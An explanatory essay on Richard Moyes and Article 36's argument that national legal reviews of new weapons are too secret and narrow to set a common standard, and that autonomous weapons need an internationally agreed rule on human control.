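# Richard Moyes and Article 36 on the limits of national legal weapons reviews

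## What is a weapons review, and who are Richard Moyes and Article 36?

Article 36 is a small British non-governmental organisation that campaigns to reduce the harm weapons do, and Richard Moyes is one of its two founders. Weapons reviews are the legal checks that states carry out on their own new weapons. Article 36 argues that these reviews are worth having but are too secret and too narrow, and that separate national checks will never produce a common standard. It concludes that autonomous weapons need an internationally agreed rule on human control.

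Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. Sensors measure things like heat, shape or movement, and the weapon strikes when the readings fit a "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when. Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. Landmines fit the definition, and so do some of the guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

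### The review duty

States must carry out these checks under article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions for international armed conflicts. The organisation took its name from that provision, so this report calls the provision "the review duty" to avoid confusion. Theróle of the provision is set out in one sentence, which requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. Most of the difficulty lies in the individual clauses.

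The first of them, "study, development, acquisition or adoption", sets when a review takes place. The ICRC lawyer Kathleen Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, takes it to cover every stage from concept to purchase. A state that makes a weapon should review the design, review it again as prototypes and test results come in, and finish before it signs a production contract. A state that buys one should finish before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot rely on the seller's word or on another government's review. "New" means new to that state, so a missile that has been on the market for decades still counts if the buyer has never owned one. A state must also review a weapon it already has if it changes how the weapon functions or joins a treaty that might affect it.

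The review duty covers any "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the protocol defines none of these terms. In *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, Vincent Boulanin (2015) follows the British military lawyer Justin McClelland. In his interpretation, a weapon is an offensive capability that a force can use against an object or an enemy combatant. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but adds to a force's offensive capability, such as a surveillance system whose data feeds into targeting. A method is the way the force uses either of them, including its tactics and rules of engagement. In 2015 lawyers still disagreed about how far the duty covered cyber tools. For Germany, the rules that the protocol introduced cover only conventional weapons.

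The phrase "in some or all circumstances" means that a reviewer has to consider a weapon's expected use as well as the weapon itself. Poison is always unlawful, while an accurate rifle becomes unlawful only when someone uses it against civilians. Because almost any weapon can be abused, states need to consider only the "normal or expected use", not every conceivable misuse, according to the ICRC's commentary on the protocol.

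A state must check its weapons against the protocol itself and any other international law that binds it. The review duty adds no limits of its own, so the result can depend on which treaties the state has joined. For example, a state that has joined the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions must reject a new cluster bomb, but a state outside the treaty would have to find grounds for rejecting it in the general rules.

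Natalia Jevglevskaja, in *International Law and Weapons Review*, counted 174 states bound by the protocol and 22 that were not, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey. The United States and Israel hold reviews anyway. The American procedure dates from 1974, three years before the protocol.

Some lawyers think the duty also applies to states outside the protocol. Lawand says it "arguably" follows from the rule that no state may use illegal weapons, since a state that takes this rule seriously has to find out whether its weapons are legal. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) describes the duty as "not new law" but a written form of the customary duty to carry out legal obligations in good faith. The ICRC's 2021 fact sheet, *Legal Review of New Weapons*, derives it from the obligation to ensure respect for humanitarian law. These are decent reasons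 for a state to check its weapons, but they are weaker support for the claim that a state outside the protocol must keep a permanent, formal review procedure, which the ICRC regards as the minimum for a state inside it.

According to Lawand, parties to the protocol must share their review procedures with one another but may keep the findings to themselves. In 2006, though, most American review reports were unclassified and open to freedom of information requests, and Sweden, Belgium and Australia also had access laws, with the usual exemptions for national security. Boulanin describes reviews as national procedures with no international oversight and no established standards for conducting them, and Jevglevskaja could identify only about twenty states that carry them out.

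### How a review runs

The protocol contains no procedure, so Lawand's guide is the closest thing to a manual. The guide grew out of an expert meeting in 2001, and government experts from ten countries commented on the drafts. It draws on the procedures that six states (Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States) had released. Its advice is not binding. The guide is now old, and no newer edition appears to have come out, although The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) reported that an update was on the way and Jevglevskaja later described the revision as still in progress.

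If an army wants to buy a rocket with a very wide blast, the office responsible for the purchase starts the review by notifying the reviewers or asking them for an opinion. In Norway and Sweden, the reviewers can also open a case on their own initiative.

Countries assign weapons reviews to different people. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden gave the job to committees. Australia gave it to the head of its military legal service, and the United States to the top lawyer (the Judge Advocate General) of the military department acquiring the weapon. A typical committee includes legal officers, a military doctor, and people from planning, logistics and engineering. Sweden's government appoints its committee itself, and has included a foreign ministry lawyer and weapons researchers. Most of the other reviewers work under the defence ministry, which also buys the weapons. Lawand sees a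 practical advantage in this, since the same ministry writes the instructions for handling the weapon, but she warns that the reviewing body must be able to act impartially.

The reviewers then need facts:

- what the rocket is for, what kinds of target it should hit, and how it does its damage
- how accurate and reliable it is, how often it fails to explode, and how large an area it covers
- what wounds it causes, how many of the wounded are likely to die, and whether field hospitals could treat the rest
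- what it does to the natural environment, and for how long

Lawand thinks reviewers should be able to order tests when they have too little information about a weapon. The US Army's rules already allowed this in 2006, including experiments on how a projectile wounds the body.

Once the reviewers have the evidence, they turn to the law, starting with bans on particular weapons. Customary law prohibits poison, chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and bullets that expand in the body, among other things. Treaties ban more weapons, the best known being anti-personnel mines, for the states that have joined them. None of the bans on particular weapons covers the rocket.

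Reviewers then apply the general rules, which cover every weapon. States agree that the rule against unnecessary suffering, which protects soldiers, forbids suffering with no military purpose. Many would also weigh the injury against the military advantage, but states differ on how to tell when a weapon breaks the rule. Some ask whether a less harmful weapon would do the same job. The rule against indiscriminate weapons protects civilians by forbidding weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. Another rule covers widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment.

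Reviewers also consider proportionality, which forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This is hard to judge in a review because it depends on what is near the target that day, so the decision normally belongs to a commander in the field. The reviewers can only ask whether the rocket could meet the test in the situations where the army expects to use it.

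If no treaty or customary rule applies, Lawand tells the reviewer to consider the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899 and appeals to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Boulanin notes that lawyers disagree about whether the clause is a test that a weapon can fail or only guidance for how the law should develop. Britain and Norway also have their reviewers consider rules that are likely to become law soon, to avoid buying weapons they would then have to scrap.

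The reviewers can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for changes to the design, or approve it with limits on its use. They would probably approve the rocket with limits. Lawand gives almost the same example, a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, which may be hard to use lawfully against targets in the middle of a civilian population. Lawand says the reviewers should attach conditions to such a weapon, and the armed forces should write those conditions into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. The weapon's legality then depends partly on soldiers following those instructions. If the reviewers reject a weapon, Lawand finds it hard to see how a state could justify going ahead with it, although Sweden and the United States both allow decisions to be appealed or re-examined.

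### Moyes, Nash and the organisation

Moyes and Thomas Nash launched Article 36 in 2011, after years of work against cluster munitions, which scatter many small explosives over a wide area. Moyes had set up and managed bomb disposal projects for the Mines Advisory Group, a British charity, before becoming director of policy at the campaign group Landmine Action and co-chair of the Cluster Munition Coalition. Nash coordinated the coalition, which grew to around 400 organisations in about 100 countries. Its campaign led to the 2008 ban on these weapons.

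It is easy to see how this left them wary of governments' own assessments. British officials had repeatedly defended cluster munitions as the product of a careful weighing of military benefits against risks to civilians. Yet in 2005, as Rappert, Moyes and colleagues (2012), in *The roles of civil society in the development of standards*, recount, the government could not point to any data it had gathered on the humanitarian impact of these weapons. (Brian Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, had done that research for Landmine Action. Nash was another of the 2012 article's four authors.)

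The political scientist Charli Carpenter met the founders in New York in May 2012. In the Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* (2012), she wrote that the organisation was named after the provision that makes governments "consider the humanitarian impacts of new weapons". This overstates what the treaty requires, which is only that governments determine whether a weapon is lawful, but it is closer to what the founders wanted from a review. She reported that they believed controls on weapons should rest on public, evidence-based analysis, and that the standard should be the same whether the people at risk are at home or abroad. Moyes and Nash (2012) made the second point by comparing weapons to medicines. Governments worry about a new drug because it might hurt their own citizens, but they generally expect the victims of a new weapon to live somewhere else.

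In a single sentence of the same essay, the two men called for an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and a better framework for reviewing new weapons. Carpenter reported that Article 36 was the first international non-governmental organisation to call officially for such a ban. So the organisation wanted both better reviews and an international rule from the start.

Moyes was managing partner of Article 36 in 2012, and its current team page lists him as a director. Until 2024 he also coordinated Stop Killer Robots, the international coalition that wants a legal instrument to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. He promoted "meaningful human control" as the central phrase in the debate on autonomous weapons, though people still dispute exactly what it means. Alongside his campaigning, he sits on the UK Ministry of Defence's advisory panel on the ethics of AI. Article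 36's funders have included the Norwegian, Irish and Austrian foreign ministries, a British government arms control centre and the AI company DeepMind. The organisation describes its work as independent of them.

Several people made the argument about weapons reviews. Moyes co-wrote the 2012 article and gave his own views at a conference in Sanremo in 2016. His colleague Elizabeth Minor wrote a briefing paper in April 2016, and Article 36 published a paper in its own name in November 2017.

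### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Much of the debate has taken place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 states parties decide by consensus, which Moyes and Nash complained in 2012 in effect gives each one a veto. They preferred the process that led to the landmine and cluster munition bans, in which willing states set a standard without waiting for the rest, though they admitted that such efforts are expensive and hard to start.

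Peys (2025) records in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to take up autonomous weapons. They began with informal expert meetings in 2014 and 2015, though Boulanin points out that the mandate for these meetings did not indicate what they should produce. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed. Weapons reviews came up constantly, and Jevglevskaja, who sat in on the group's meetings in March 2019, thought a lay participant could easily have concluded that most of the states present conducted them conscientiously.

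By the summer of 2026 the group had a draft set of elements for a rule, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument on that basis in 2027. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the parties, meeting in Geneva in November 2026, could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

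## Why do they say national reviews are too secret and too narrow?

The complaint applies to reviews of every kind of weapon, and Moyes and his colleagues were making it before diplomats began discussing autonomous ones. Moyes and Nash made it most fully in a 2012 article with Brian Rappert and the lawyer Anna Crowe. They thought the review duty was well meant but weak, because it lets each government choose its own procedure and gives nobody the job of checking. Moyes returned to the subject in September 2016 at a conference in Sanremo, Italy, on a panel with two government lawyers. Their remarks appear in the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Weapons and the International Rule of Law* (2017).

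### Secrecy and the number of states that hold reviews

The Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese, whom Rappert and colleagues quote, pointed out in 1979 that states had no way to verify each other's compliance because the treaty did not require them to publish their reviews. Officials at Sanremo confirmed that little had changed. Marie Van Hoofstat, who had been secretary of Belgium's review commission, said that its reviews are not public. Richard Batty, from the Ministry of Defence office that reviews British weapons, said that many of the things he deals with are state secrets, and he thought it unrealistic to put them in an international database or submit them to an independent review. Britain publishes a description of its procedure, about two and a half pages long, but no figures on how many reviews it holds.

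The conference organisers asked the Russian lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov to explain how Russia reviews weapons. He searched the legislation and talked unofficially to civil servants, arms executives and retired officers, but none of them could confirm that the defence ministry carried out any such review. If it did, he added, the results would be classified, and even accidentally disclosing a state secret can bring up to four years in prison.

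Yet Russia told the other CCW states in 2019 that it complies with the review duty, and Jevglevskaja lists it among the reviewing states. The published counts of reviewing states mostly reflect governments' own statements, and they differ partly because people count different things.

By 2006, nine states had confirmed to the ICRC that they had a review mechanism. For the 2012 article, Rappert and colleagues sorted countries by how much they had disclosed. Seven had formal procedures with publicly available details: Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Denmark, France and Germany also seemed to have formal procedures, but the details did not appear to be public. Another thirteen, including Canada, Russia, Brazil and South Africa, had indicated that they might hold some kind of review but had not given enough information to confirm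 it.

Boulanin wrote in November 2015 that fewer than 20 states were known to have a formal mechanism. Five months later, Elizabeth Minor's briefing paper for Article 36 put the number of states with known review processes at "less than thirty". Both can be right if the larger figure includes informal processes. Canada would then count only toward the larger figure. Its top military lawyer, Blaise Cathcart, told the Sanremo conference that Canada fully complied with the review duty but had not yet kept its promise to the ICRC to make its process formal.

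The most recent figure, in Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026), is again "fewer than 20", but he took it from The Strategist's 2019 article, so it is not a new count. Jevglevskaja's "at least twenty" is older than Buchan's article but much better documented. She started with the ICRC's nine and added four countries whose reviewers she had interviewed (Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland). The other seven had declared their compliance or described their approach in connection with CCW talks: Argentina, Denmark, Finland, Israel, Italy, Mexico and Russia.

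Eighteen of her twenty states (all but the United States and Israel) have joined the protocol, and they make up about one in ten of its parties. The true share of parties that hold reviews could be higher, since a state that holds them without telling anyone would not be counted. These figures don't measure how many weapons a state reviews or how thoroughly. There has been some progress on openness (Denmark released its rules in 2018), but the ICRC's *Power of humanity* (2022) still said that getting states to conduct rigorous reviews would take sustained effort.

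### What the reviews leave out

Rappert and colleagues also think that many of the states that do hold reviews interpret the duty too narrowly. They give four examples.

One criticism is that reviewers mainly check whether a weapon belongs to an explicitly prohibited category and pay less attention to the general rules, which are harder to interpret. This does not quite fit what officials described at Sanremo. The Belgian commission considers the general rules before specific bans, and it usually spends most of its time on unnecessary suffering. But as these officials read them, the general rules exclude very little. Van Hoofstat said the commission had never had much difficulty with the rule against indiscriminate weapons, because a weapon breaks it only if nobody can direct it at a target at all. Moyes observed that a very large grey area lies between a weapon like that and a highly accurate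 one. Reviewers may well apply the general rules, then, but with a standard so low that almost every weapon meets it.

Many states also review only the physical weapon in its normal use, and neglect the "means or methods of warfare" that the treaty mentions. Rappert and colleagues cite James Fry, who finds the ICRC's test of "normal or expected use" too narrow and argues that a reviewer should consider any use the state anticipates, normal or not. Cathcart was answering a more extreme demand when he said that Canada's review does not test every scenario in which soldiers might misuse a weapon. No reviewer could do that, and Fry does not ask for it. Practice varies, and British reviewers look at military doctrine, ships, aircraft and cyber tools, a fairly broad reading of the treaty.

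Some states leave the decision to military lawyers, who need not consult anyone else. Britain has no review committee. Three lawyers, one from each armed service, do the reviews, and two sign each piece of advice. Batty said they have unlimited access to specialists and that he would not sign until he understood the weapon. Belgium gives a doctor a permanent seat on its review body. Moyes was more concerned that none of these arrangements represents the foreign civilians most at risk.

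The last complaint is that most states never look at a weapon again in light of what it did on the battlefield. This seems the most serious of the four, because reviewers could use a second look to catch what they missed the first time.

### Controlling a weapon before anyone knows what it does

Rappert and colleagues use David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* to explain why the timing matters so much. Collingridge described a dilemma in which a government can easily restrict a technology while it is young but has trouble justifying the restriction, because nothing bad has happened yet. By the time the harm is obvious, people have spent the money, reorganised their institutions and built careers around the technology, so restricting it is slow and expensive. Collingridge preferred staying flexible to the usual response of trying to forecast better, and Rappert and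 colleagues conclude that states need to keep learning from how their weapons perform in use.

A review that ends at purchase cannot do this, because testers do not fire new weapons at people and, as Moyes said at Sanremo, some patterns of harm emerge only over time. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions came after armies had used both widely and civilians had suffered as a result.

Cluster munitions are also the critics' main example of a government that did not learn. Rappert (2005) analysed more than 900 entries in the British parliamentary record from 1990 to 2005 for *Out of Balance*, a Landmine Action report that Moyes edited. In April 2003, the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, told the House of Commons he was "confident that the right balance has been struck" in using cluster bombs. Three months later, an MP asked what reviews the ministry had made of civilian casualties from unexploded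 bomblets in the Gulf, Kosovo and Afghanistan. The armed forces minister, Adam Ingram, said it had made none. Rappert also found that officials preferred manufacturers' claims about failure rates to evidence from the field, and dismissed other organisations' data despite having none of their own. The government kept the RBL755 cluster bomb in service after classing its failure rate as "unacceptable".

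The 2012 article names no minister who used the phrase "careful weighing", though Moyes told the story in much the same words at Sanremo.

According to Moyes (2007), in *UXO and proportionality assessments*, the ministry told Landmine Action that it already took the risk from unexploded munitions into account when it judged whether attacks in Kosovo and Iraq were proportionate. On Rappert's evidence, though, officials had not gone back to check whether their estimates were accurate. Hoon and Ingram were defending weapons already in use, not describing a formal weapons review, but a reviewer who gets the facts from the same ministry will lack the same information.

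### Can secret reviews produce a common standard?

Moyes argued at Sanremo that national reviews cannot build common international standards because they almost inevitably involve secrecy. If one country rejects a weapon because it considers the effects unacceptable, other countries can follow that judgement only if they know about it and the reasons for it. They need the same information to object if the country approves the weapon.

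In support, he said that over the previous twenty years, new law on weapons had come from aid workers, doctors and campaigners who collected evidence of harm and took it to international meetings. Rappert and colleagues had similarly observed in 2012 that they knew of few if any cases in which a state found a problem with a weapon in its own review and then promoted a new international standard.

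Reviewers do talk to each other, though. In 2015 Britain hosted a forum at Shrivenham, mainly for governments, so that states could learn from each other's reviews. The ICRC's Gilles Giacca suggested that if countries disclosed their procedures, they could eventually develop shared standards or best practices. That might well make reviews more alike. But two countries can follow the same procedure and reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon, and if neither publishes its conclusion, nobody else will know. Secrecy also hinders reviewers. Van Hoofstat said the Belgian commission sometimes cannot get the information it needs from other countries, for security reasons.

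Moyes did not blame the reviewers. He found the secrecy understandable and did not think it unreasonable that reviews do so little to curb harm. In his view, a review tests whether a weapon is legal, not how much harm it will do or whether the world is better off with it, and he doubted that anyone had set up reviews to answer those questions. This is milder than the 2012 article, in which he and his co-authors held that democracies have a duty to justify new weapons morally as well as legally. It also shifts the criticism from the reviewers to anyone who claims that reviews are enough.

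### Do reviews ever stop a weapon?

At Sanremo, someone asked Cathcart and Michael Meier, a law-of-war adviser at the US Department of Defense, whether they knew of any weapon that a review had changed or stopped. Neither named one that had been stopped. Cathcart said military lawyers work with a weapon's buyers and users throughout its development and tell them what they need to fix, with the goal of never having to reject it. Meier said it would be a disservice to everyone to declare a weapon unlawful after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Batty had made the same point earlier that day, and said he generally does not answer when people ask how often he finds a weapon illegal.

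This is plausible. Britain, for example, takes formal legal advice when it commits money to development, when it commits to the full purchase, and when the equipment enters service, so its lawyers are unlikely to find a new problem at the end. But an almost complete lack of rejections could mean either that a system catches every fault early or that it approves everything. To know which, an outsider would need to see the early advice, or at least a list of designs that changed because of it. Belgium does not release its reviews, and Britain does not even publish totals. The United States may be easier to check, since most of its review reports were unclassified in 2006, but a finished report might not mention what the designers dropped on the lawyers' advice.

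Rappert and colleagues also worried that once a state has invested heavily in a technology, its lawyers may feel pressure to defend it, especially when the military advantages look certain and the long-term harm does not. If the state brings its lawyers in early, less money is at stake when they first speak up, but they also become part of the team building the weapon.

The clearest documented effects of reviews are limits on how weapons are used. Cathcart described a long-range acoustic device, a very powerful loudspeaker for hailing ships, which can burst eardrums at close range. Canada's review allowed its forces to hail people with it but not to use it as a weapon. He also said that Canadian military police carry expanding bullets for enforcing discipline among their own troops, but must keep them separate from their combat ammunition. Reviews may also have some effect before any lawyer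 is involved. A Russian arms executive told Tuzmukhamedov that the last thing he needed was a product that broke international rules and embarrassed both the seller and the buyer.

Minor's paper for Article 36 cited "a lack of evidence" that reviews had prevented states from adopting problematic weapons. Her reference for this is the 2012 article, but its remark about missing examples covered only states that reject a weapon and then campaign for a new standard. The lack of evidence is real, but it only weakly supports the idea that reviews never stop anything, because a successful review might well be secret too. Neither side has published records that would settle the matter.

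Meier also disputed the claim that reviewers never return to a weapon. He said American lawyers review a weapon again whenever a modification changes how it functions. Cathcart added that Canadian soldiers who think of a new use for a standard weapon must wait for authorisation, which requires a review. But an unmodified weapon can kill more civilians than expected, and nothing in Meier's account would require another review for that reason. Cathcart came closer to answering Moyes when he said that later information about environmental damage can cause Canada to reconsider.

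Cathcart said that Canada deals with ethics separately. A senior official runs a policy review alongside the legal one, consulting people inside and outside the defence department, and asks whether Canada wants the weapon even if it is lawful. This is a good answer to the charge that nobody asks the wider questions, at least for Canada. It is a weaker answer to Moyes's point about common standards, because one country still makes the decision. The two men agreed on quite a lot. Cathcart accepted that reviews were never meant to fix everything and welcomed campaigners' role in holding states to account, but he feared that too much cynicism about reviews would encourage states to give up on them.

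### Lessons from medicines

Article 36 has looked outside the military for models of better reviews, including the approval of drugs. After British forces used CS gas widely in Northern Ireland in the late 1960s, a government committee under Harold Himsworth concluded that officials should treat such chemicals more like medicines than weapons when deciding whether to approve them. Rappert and colleagues thought the same approach could work for weapons in general. A state would test a weapon before deployment in a way that outsiders could scrutinise, publish its evidence and criteria, and monitor the weapon's effects in use, much as regulators track a drug's side effects. They thought an international body to scrutinise weapons was politically implausible at the time, and suggested formal coordination between governments instead.

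The organisation later worked with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to compare weapons reviews with British and European rules on medicines, pesticides, nuclear power and police weapons. In an April 2016 paper for Article 36, Minor presented the first findings and argued that reviews should have several phases, involve experts from different fields and consider human health carefully. Reviews should be repeated automatically, with an extra review when new evidence of harm appears. Independent bodies should enforce compliance, politicians should be clearly accountable for the outcome, and states should consider making some results public. Minor also asked the CCW to discuss reviews of all weapons separately from the talks on autonomous ones.

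Parts of this already exist, such as Britain's three rounds of advice and Belgium's doctor. The extra review after new evidence would respond most directly to Collingridge's dilemma. States could probably adopt it without revealing much, since a lot of the evidence would come from hospitals and aid groups. Officials like Batty would be far less likely to accept independent enforcement.

The comparison with medicines also has limits. A drug company needs approval from an independent regulator, and doctors can report side effects. A defence ministry, by contrast, largely approves its own purchases, and it may have to collect evidence of a weapon's effects in a country where its forces have just dropped bombs.

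In the late 1990s, the ICRC's SIrUS project tried, with little success, to use medical data on wounds and death rates to define unnecessary suffering objectively. Cathcart said Canada valued the medical data but disagreed with the project because it paid too little attention to military necessity. Moyes told the same panel that he was not sure there was much appetite for trying general criteria again.

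## Why do they think reviews cannot settle what is acceptable in autonomous weapons?

When the CCW's parties discussed autonomous weapons in 2015, several governments suggested that weapons reviews could deal with much of the problem. Six of them, including Russia, the United States and the Netherlands, outlined their own procedures. Britain's delegation called reviews a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Minor (2016) argued the opposite in *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a briefing paper for the next expert meeting.

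### The argument in the 2016 paper

Reduced to its steps, Minor's argument is this:

1. A weapons review tests a weapon against existing law.
2. Existing law contains no agreed level of human control over a weapon.
3. Reviewers in different countries therefore have no common test for the main question about autonomous weapons.
4. Without a common test, states will reach different results, often permissive ones, and each approval becomes a precedent for the next.
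5. Only states that want an autonomous weapon will review it, although the consequences are global.

She concludes that states must agree on how much control a weapon has to leave to its users. Reviewers could then check weapons against that rule, which would make their job easier because many of them look first for an explicit ban.

Reviews apply existing law, but they don't all start from the same body of rules. Minor points out in a paper for Article 36 that some states' reviewers consider human rights law and others do not.

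Minor expects permissive results because reviewers have tended to read the law narrowly. The precedents she has in mind are probably domestic, since she says that a national review sets no legal standard for anyone else. A ministry that has approved a weapon with a little autonomy will find it easier to approve one with slightly more, and nobody ever considers the whole series at once.

The claim that only interested states will do the reviewing is true of every weapon, since countries approve new rifles without asking their neighbours. Minor answers that autonomous weapons would change the part humans play in the use of force everywhere, while a reviewer looks at one purchase at a time. She thinks it would be wrong to leave a decision about the future of warfare to a small team made up mostly of lawyers. She also objects that relying on reviews lets development continue until a state decides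 to hold one, as if these weapons were inevitable. The treaty requires review to start when a weapon is still an idea, so this complaint is about how states behave.

The general rules in Additional Protocol I were so broad that states created the CCW as a forum for agreeing on bans of particular weapons. Minor thought that sending autonomous weapons back to national reviewers would defeat that purpose.

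The ICRC took a similar view in 2015, when it told states they could not leave the fundamental questions "solely" to national reviews. It also suggested that states could learn from how they had kept existing weapons with autonomous functions within the law. Minor liked this idea, but noticed that the governments calling for more sharing mostly meant sharing their procedures, not their conclusions about particular weapons. She did not want states to spend years improving reviews as a first step towards a rule, because she expected this to take time and resources away from negotiating one.

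### Stretching the word "attack"

Moyes's other argument would apply even if every state reviewed its weapons carefully. Commanders have to make certain legal judgements about each attack, including whether it is proportionate. But existing law gives no guidance on how long an attack may last or how large an area it may cover, as Minor told a House of Lords committee in April 2023 in *Written Evidence (AIW0017)*.

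Suppose a commander wants to destroy an air-defence radar. With an ordinary missile, she can find the radar, look at what is around it and decide whether to fire. She could instead send a loitering munition, which flies over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target profile. She can probably still check the area first if the munition searches two square kilometres for ten minutes. But if a group of them searches a whole province for a day, her one judgement has to cover dozens of possible strikes, in places she has not looked at and at times she cannot predict. The roboticist Noel Sharkey pointed out, when he and Moyes gave evidence to the Lords, that one of the radars might be on the roof of a hospital (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

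In the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's record of the 2016 Sanremo conference, Moyes warns that the idea of an attack needs boundaries, or it could expand until the commander's legal judgement is "effectively meaningless".

Weapons reviewers are badly placed to catch an overly broad definition of an attack. They ask whether a weapon would be lawful in its expected use, but the armed forces decide what that use is. If military doctrine treats a day-long search of a province as a single attack, the reviewers will probably assess it as one.

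Better target recognition would not remove the problem. Article 36 states explicitly in its November 2017 paper that the argument does not depend on predictions about what machines will be able to do. Even if a munition never mistook a lorry for a radar, the commander would not know who was standing next to the radar when it struck.

Moyes doesn't apply the argument to every autonomous weapon. At Sanremo he agreed with Meier that some autonomous functions had made the use of force more predictable. He told the Lords that missile defence systems, which watch a patch of sky for a particular radar signature, operate under effective control. Loitering munitions like the HAROP were "on the boundaries" of what he would accept. He was not sure that any existing weapon was clearly impossible to control, and he worries mostly about how the technology will develop.

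### When does a change make a weapon new?

A review might approve an armed drone that a pilot controls remotely. If the air force later connects it to a separate computer that selects targets or signals it to fire, the drone becomes part of an autonomous weapon, even though its airframe and missiles are the same. In its November 2017 paper, Article 36 used a drone like this to argue that lawyers should review the reconfigured system as a whole, even if its parts are in different places. The treaty's wording supports this argument, because the review duty covers new means and methods of warfare as well as new weapons.

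American lawyers would probably agree, given Meier's account of how they handle modifications. But a software update is much harder to notice than a new warhead, and a different sensor or a few lines of code can change what a weapon treats as a target. Britain's three reviewers would struggle to fully review every update, but if they reviewed none, their original approval would soon mean very little. Someone has to decide which changes matter, and the treaty sets no rule for doing so.

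Machine learning makes the decision harder, because a weapon that kept learning after launch would no longer be the weapon the lawyers had approved. Moyes told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that continuing to learn target profiles during an operation was "straightforwardly" incompatible with effective control. Paddy Walker, a former cavalry officer who researches these weapons, said that a commander who sends out several learning machines on a Tuesday will have different machines by Wednesday, and may not know whether the one behind the hill received its software update.

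An army can avoid this by freezing the software before launch, but it may still not know what the software has learned. A system trained on pictures of tanks might recognise them very well even if nobody can say which features it relies on. Among the questions that Article 36 wanted the British government to answer, Minor included whether Britain would accept a weapon if its users knew what it was supposed to hit, but not which physical characteristics it would respond to. Reviewers can test such a weapon, but they can't be sure that it will behave the same way outside the test conditions.

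Sharkey went further and said that reviewing an autonomous weapon was "almost impossible", since there was no formal way to test one and simulations could not show how it would behave against other military systems. Lord Browne, a committee member, asked Moyes whether he agreed. Moyes did not address the technical claim. He replied that reviews were important but that existing law gave reviewers too little to test against. Better testing methods would weaken Sharkey's objection but would not resolve Moyes's question of how much control was enough.

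In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the US military should treat software that fires nothing itself as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and direct force without a human operator. They say people still tend to think of the drone as the weapon, even when the important decisions happen in the software that commands it. Their main example of such software is Delta, which Ukraine uses to coordinate a force with about 400 types of drone. They expect these programs eventually to make decisions at every stage from detecting a target to striking it.

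Bondar and Mande want the United States to field these systems faster, so they are not natural allies of Article 36. Yet their proposal leads to much the same conclusion as the example of the reconfigured drone, that a review of only the aircraft can miss the part that makes the decision. Software that only recommends targets to a person would not be an autonomous weapon under their definition, though it could still be a "means of warfare" that a state has to review.

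### The case for existing law

Britain argues that the rules on armed conflict are general enough to cover new technology. In a 2023 statement to the group of experts, the UK government said there was "no gap" in how they apply to autonomous weapons. The following year, in a submission to the UN, it said that the law covers every military capability used in hostilities, without waivers or exemptions, and that it opposed any attempt to dilute the law. This implies that a commander must obey the same rules whether she uses a rifle or a loitering munition, and that if she can't obey them with a particular weapon, its use is already unlawful and a competent reviewer should notice.

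Britain's policy since 2022 has been to reject systems that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Ministry of Defence witnesses told the Lords committee that weapons reviews were one of the safeguards that kept British weapons lawful. On this view, Britain already has a standard for human involvement and people to enforce it.

Minor (2024), in *Why the new UK government should support a treaty on autonomous weapons*, wrote that the Conservative government had called a possible treaty "a threat to UK defence interests". She hoped that Labour, which had just taken office, would change course. Westminster Brief's *Autonomous weapons systems* records that in June 2025 the armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, told MPs that Britain would always comply with international humanitarian law. That commitment is compatible with either supporting or opposing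 a treaty. Three months later, 42 countries said that the group of experts' draft was ready for negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* reported that Britain did not join them, even though it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

The Dutch government challenged Minor's premise more directly in October 2017. It rejected fully autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, but described that control as "a standard deriving from existing legislation and practices". Partly for this reason, it saw no need for a new law setting out the standard. The reasoning is attractive because the law requires a commander to judge proportionality and take precautions, and nobody can do either without some control over what the weapon will do. So the law already requires control, and a reviewer can reject a weapon that makes control impossible.

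Article 36 replied a month later that even if the principle was implicit in existing law, states should make it explicit, because autonomy threatened to erode the legal terms on which the principle depended. The Netherlands has since moved towards that view. By July 2024, it was among the NATO members that Minor listed as supporting a binding instrument. It also chairs the group of experts and has led the work on the group's draft since 2024, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), although a chair's draft is not a statement of national policy. The change of position does not prove that the Dutch were wrong about the law in 2017, since a government can believe that a rule already exists and still want it in writing.

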